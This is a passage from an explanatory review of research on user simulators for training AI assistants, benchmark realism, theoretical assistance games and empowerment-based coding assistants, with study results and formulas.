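UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on this index, and the other three models trained to imitate people also scored below most general ones. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to difficulty following detailed instructions. A customer-service task requires the simulated user to follow a script with particular orders and dates, whereas UserLM-8b learned from open conversations with only a general goal. So which simulator is most realistic depends on the task. In a small trial, a prompt based on the study's findings made some behaviours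 more human but lowered the overall index from 70.9 to 64.6.

The rules of a benchmark can also make its users unrealistic. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that the simulated customer in τ-bench stops only when its goal is met, so it can never decide against a purchase. *UserProxyBench* (2026) reports that simulated users violated their instructions in nearly a quarter of the agents' successful runs. If this happens in training, an assistant can earn reward for a success that depended on the user's mistake.

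*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) reports more favourable evidence, based on 909 conversations about mathematics tutoring and document writing. Simulators given a profile of a user's background and writing style agreed fairly well with human judgements of the assistants, with a rank correlation of 0.7 on both tasks. That makes them useful for comparing finished assistants. Training is more demanding, because the assistant can adapt to the simulator's peculiarities.

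### Does the practice help real users?

The most direct test is *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, May 2026), which trained several copies of one assistant with 3 billion weights, changing only the simulated user. The simplest simulator was a language model instructed to act like a person. Improved versions began with a real user's opening message or received a personality trait, such as impatience. The last was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages. Conversations lasted at most five turns. Language models given the user's goal scored each conversation as a whole, while the assistant received only the messages.

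Then 283 people wrote blog posts, stories or personal statements with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn. The assistant trained with the simple role-player won 50.6 per cent of comparisons against the untrained one, no better than chance. The one trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1 per cent against the untrained assistant and 57.3 per cent against the one trained with the role-player.

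Automated tests suggest why the role-player failed. Each assistant talked to simulators it had not trained with, and judges scored the conversations from 0 to 100.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with the simple role-player | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
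| Another fine-tuned simulator, based on later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the role-playing model learned skills that worked mostly with users like that model. Making the role-playing model larger made no significant difference, but making the fine-tuned simulator larger produced a better assistant. On a benchmark of real requests, the assistant trained with the larger simulator won 75 per cent of comparisons with the untrained one, compared with 68 per cent for the standard size. On that benchmark, the fine-tuned simulator helped most with creative writing, role-play and editing, and did not clearly help with mathematics or programming, where there is usually one correct answer.

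These findings are hard to reconcile with those of Wu and colleagues, whose assistant did help people with the same kinds of writing after training with a role-player. The two projects used different assistants, algorithms and scores. Wu and colleagues also rewarded short, engaging conversations, so their gain may have come from the score instead of the simulated user. Suh and colleagues' experiment isolates the effect of the simulator better, but it covers one small assistant and three kinds of writing.

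The fine-tuned simulator still depends on the assumption that each user has a settled goal and that the conversation reveals it. Before training, a language model summarised each real conversation into a goal, which the simulated user then pursued. If a user asked for a formal email out of habit but would have preferred a casual one, the summary would record a wish for formality. A single goal also cannot represent a user who is still finding out what she likes.

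Like a reward model, a simulator can also go out of date, because it learned from conversations with particular assistants and a policy in training may produce conversations unlike those. Suh and colleagues suggested continuing from the openings of real conversations, or retraining the simulator in rounds, which resembles the batches of preference labels that OpenAI adopted in 2020. Researchers are also trying to get more from existing records. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) describes training on 3,200 real conversations from five datasets, then having a language model rate how closely simulated users match the originals. These ratings cost much less than asking hundreds of people, but they measure resemblance, not whether an assistant trained with the simulator helps anyone.

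### Learning to cooperate without a simulator

Theorists have studied what a human and an assistant can achieve if neither starts with a model of the other. In the setting of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, each round begins with the human observing what she currently wants, $\theta^{(t)}$. She takes an action, the assistant sees it and responds, and both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. The measure of success is assistance regret,

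$$R^\alpha_T = \alpha \max_{\pi_H, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta^{(t)}\big) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(\pi^{(t)}_H, \pi^{(t)}_A; \theta^{(t)}\big).$$

The first sum is what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned over all $T$ rounds, and the second is what the two players earned. The players have to match the best pair when $\alpha = 1$, and reach only a fraction $\alpha$ of its reward when $\alpha$ is smaller.

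Checking every pair of policies is impractical. With ten possible wishes and five actions for each player, there are $5^{10} \times 5^5$ pairs, or about 30 billion. But an assistant's policy is a list of conventions of the form "if she does this, I do that", and for each wish the human uses whichever convention serves her best. The more conventions the list already has, the less a new one adds, a property called submodularity. Fast algorithms for submodular problems can guarantee $1 - 1/e$ of the optimum, or about 63 per cent. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues achieved this fraction and proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger one unless RP and NP, two complexity classes that theorists believe to be different, are the same.

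The algorithms' total shortfall from the 63 per cent level grows roughly like $T^{3/4}$, so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the players agree in advance on a code that the human can use to signal through actions which policy the assistant should follow, the growth slows to about $\sqrt{T}$, which is nearly the best possible. The $T^{3/4}$ bound also contains a factor that depends on the number of actions. If the human and the assistant have ten actions each, this factor is 100, and the bound gives no guarantee until about 100 million rounds, even ignoring its logarithmic factor. Real performance may be much better than this worst case, but the result does not yet describe a usable assistant.

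The setting is also narrower than a conversation. Each round consists of one action and one response, with no lasting effects, and all options come from finite lists. The assistant sees the reward after every round. The human's wishes can change, but not in reaction to what the assistant does, so the guarantee does not cover an assistant that influences what she wants. The human also has to run a learning algorithm of her own, which Maria will not do.

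A second result from 2026 gives an exact solution for a special case. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, by Lazarski and Fisac, still describes assistance games in general as intractable. It covers games in which one well-chosen human action can reveal the goal. In its example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks. For shape A, the person's only sensible next move is to place a block at the side. For shape B, she could place it at the side or on top. If the robot assumes that she acts as she would alone, a block at the side raises its belief in A from $b$ to

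$$\frac{b \times 1}{b \times 1 + (1-b) \times \tfrac{1}{2}} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

A robot that starts with a belief of 0.2 in A reaches only 0.33, so it builds B, and the person cannot stop it. A robot that expects her to choose moves that signal her goal interprets the block at the side as meaning A, because she would have signalled B by putting a block on top. Lazarski and Fisac proved that one round of this reasoning is enough to find an optimal pair of policies for such games. This produces the same teaching effect as in the kitchen experiments with much less computation, though again for only a few goals.

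### Helping without guessing the goal

Another approach doesn't require the assistant to infer the human's goal. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) presents an algorithm that trains the assistant to increase the human's empowerment, a measure of how much her next actions can influence what happens later. For example, an assistant can help by opening doors without knowing where she wants to go. The algorithm estimates empowerment from recorded behaviour and turns the estimate into a reward for ordinary reinforcement learning.

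Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. They describe empowerment methods as a special case of the assistance game, in which empowerment stands in for the unknown reward. Their method needs only existing programs. At a random point in a program, a language model $\hat\pi$ measures how predictable the following text is, and the assistant learns to write the longest continuation that is still predictable enough:

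$$i^* = \max\big\{\, i : -\log \hat\pi(\text{next } i \text{ tokens} \mid \text{text so far}) < \eta \,\big\}.$$

A higher threshold $\eta$ allows longer suggestions. The assistant writes the routine parts and stops where the programmer has a real decision to make. In a study with 18 programmers, 78 per cent preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. The programmers accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often, and it made 38 per cent fewer of them.

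This approach needs no list of goals, simulated user in training or comparison labels. But the assistant never learns what a particular person prefers, which limits what it can do. In Maria's emails, it could complete her address and the standard closing lines. It would stop at the greeting to Dr Weber and let Maria choose the tone, because "Dear" and "Hi" are both plausible.
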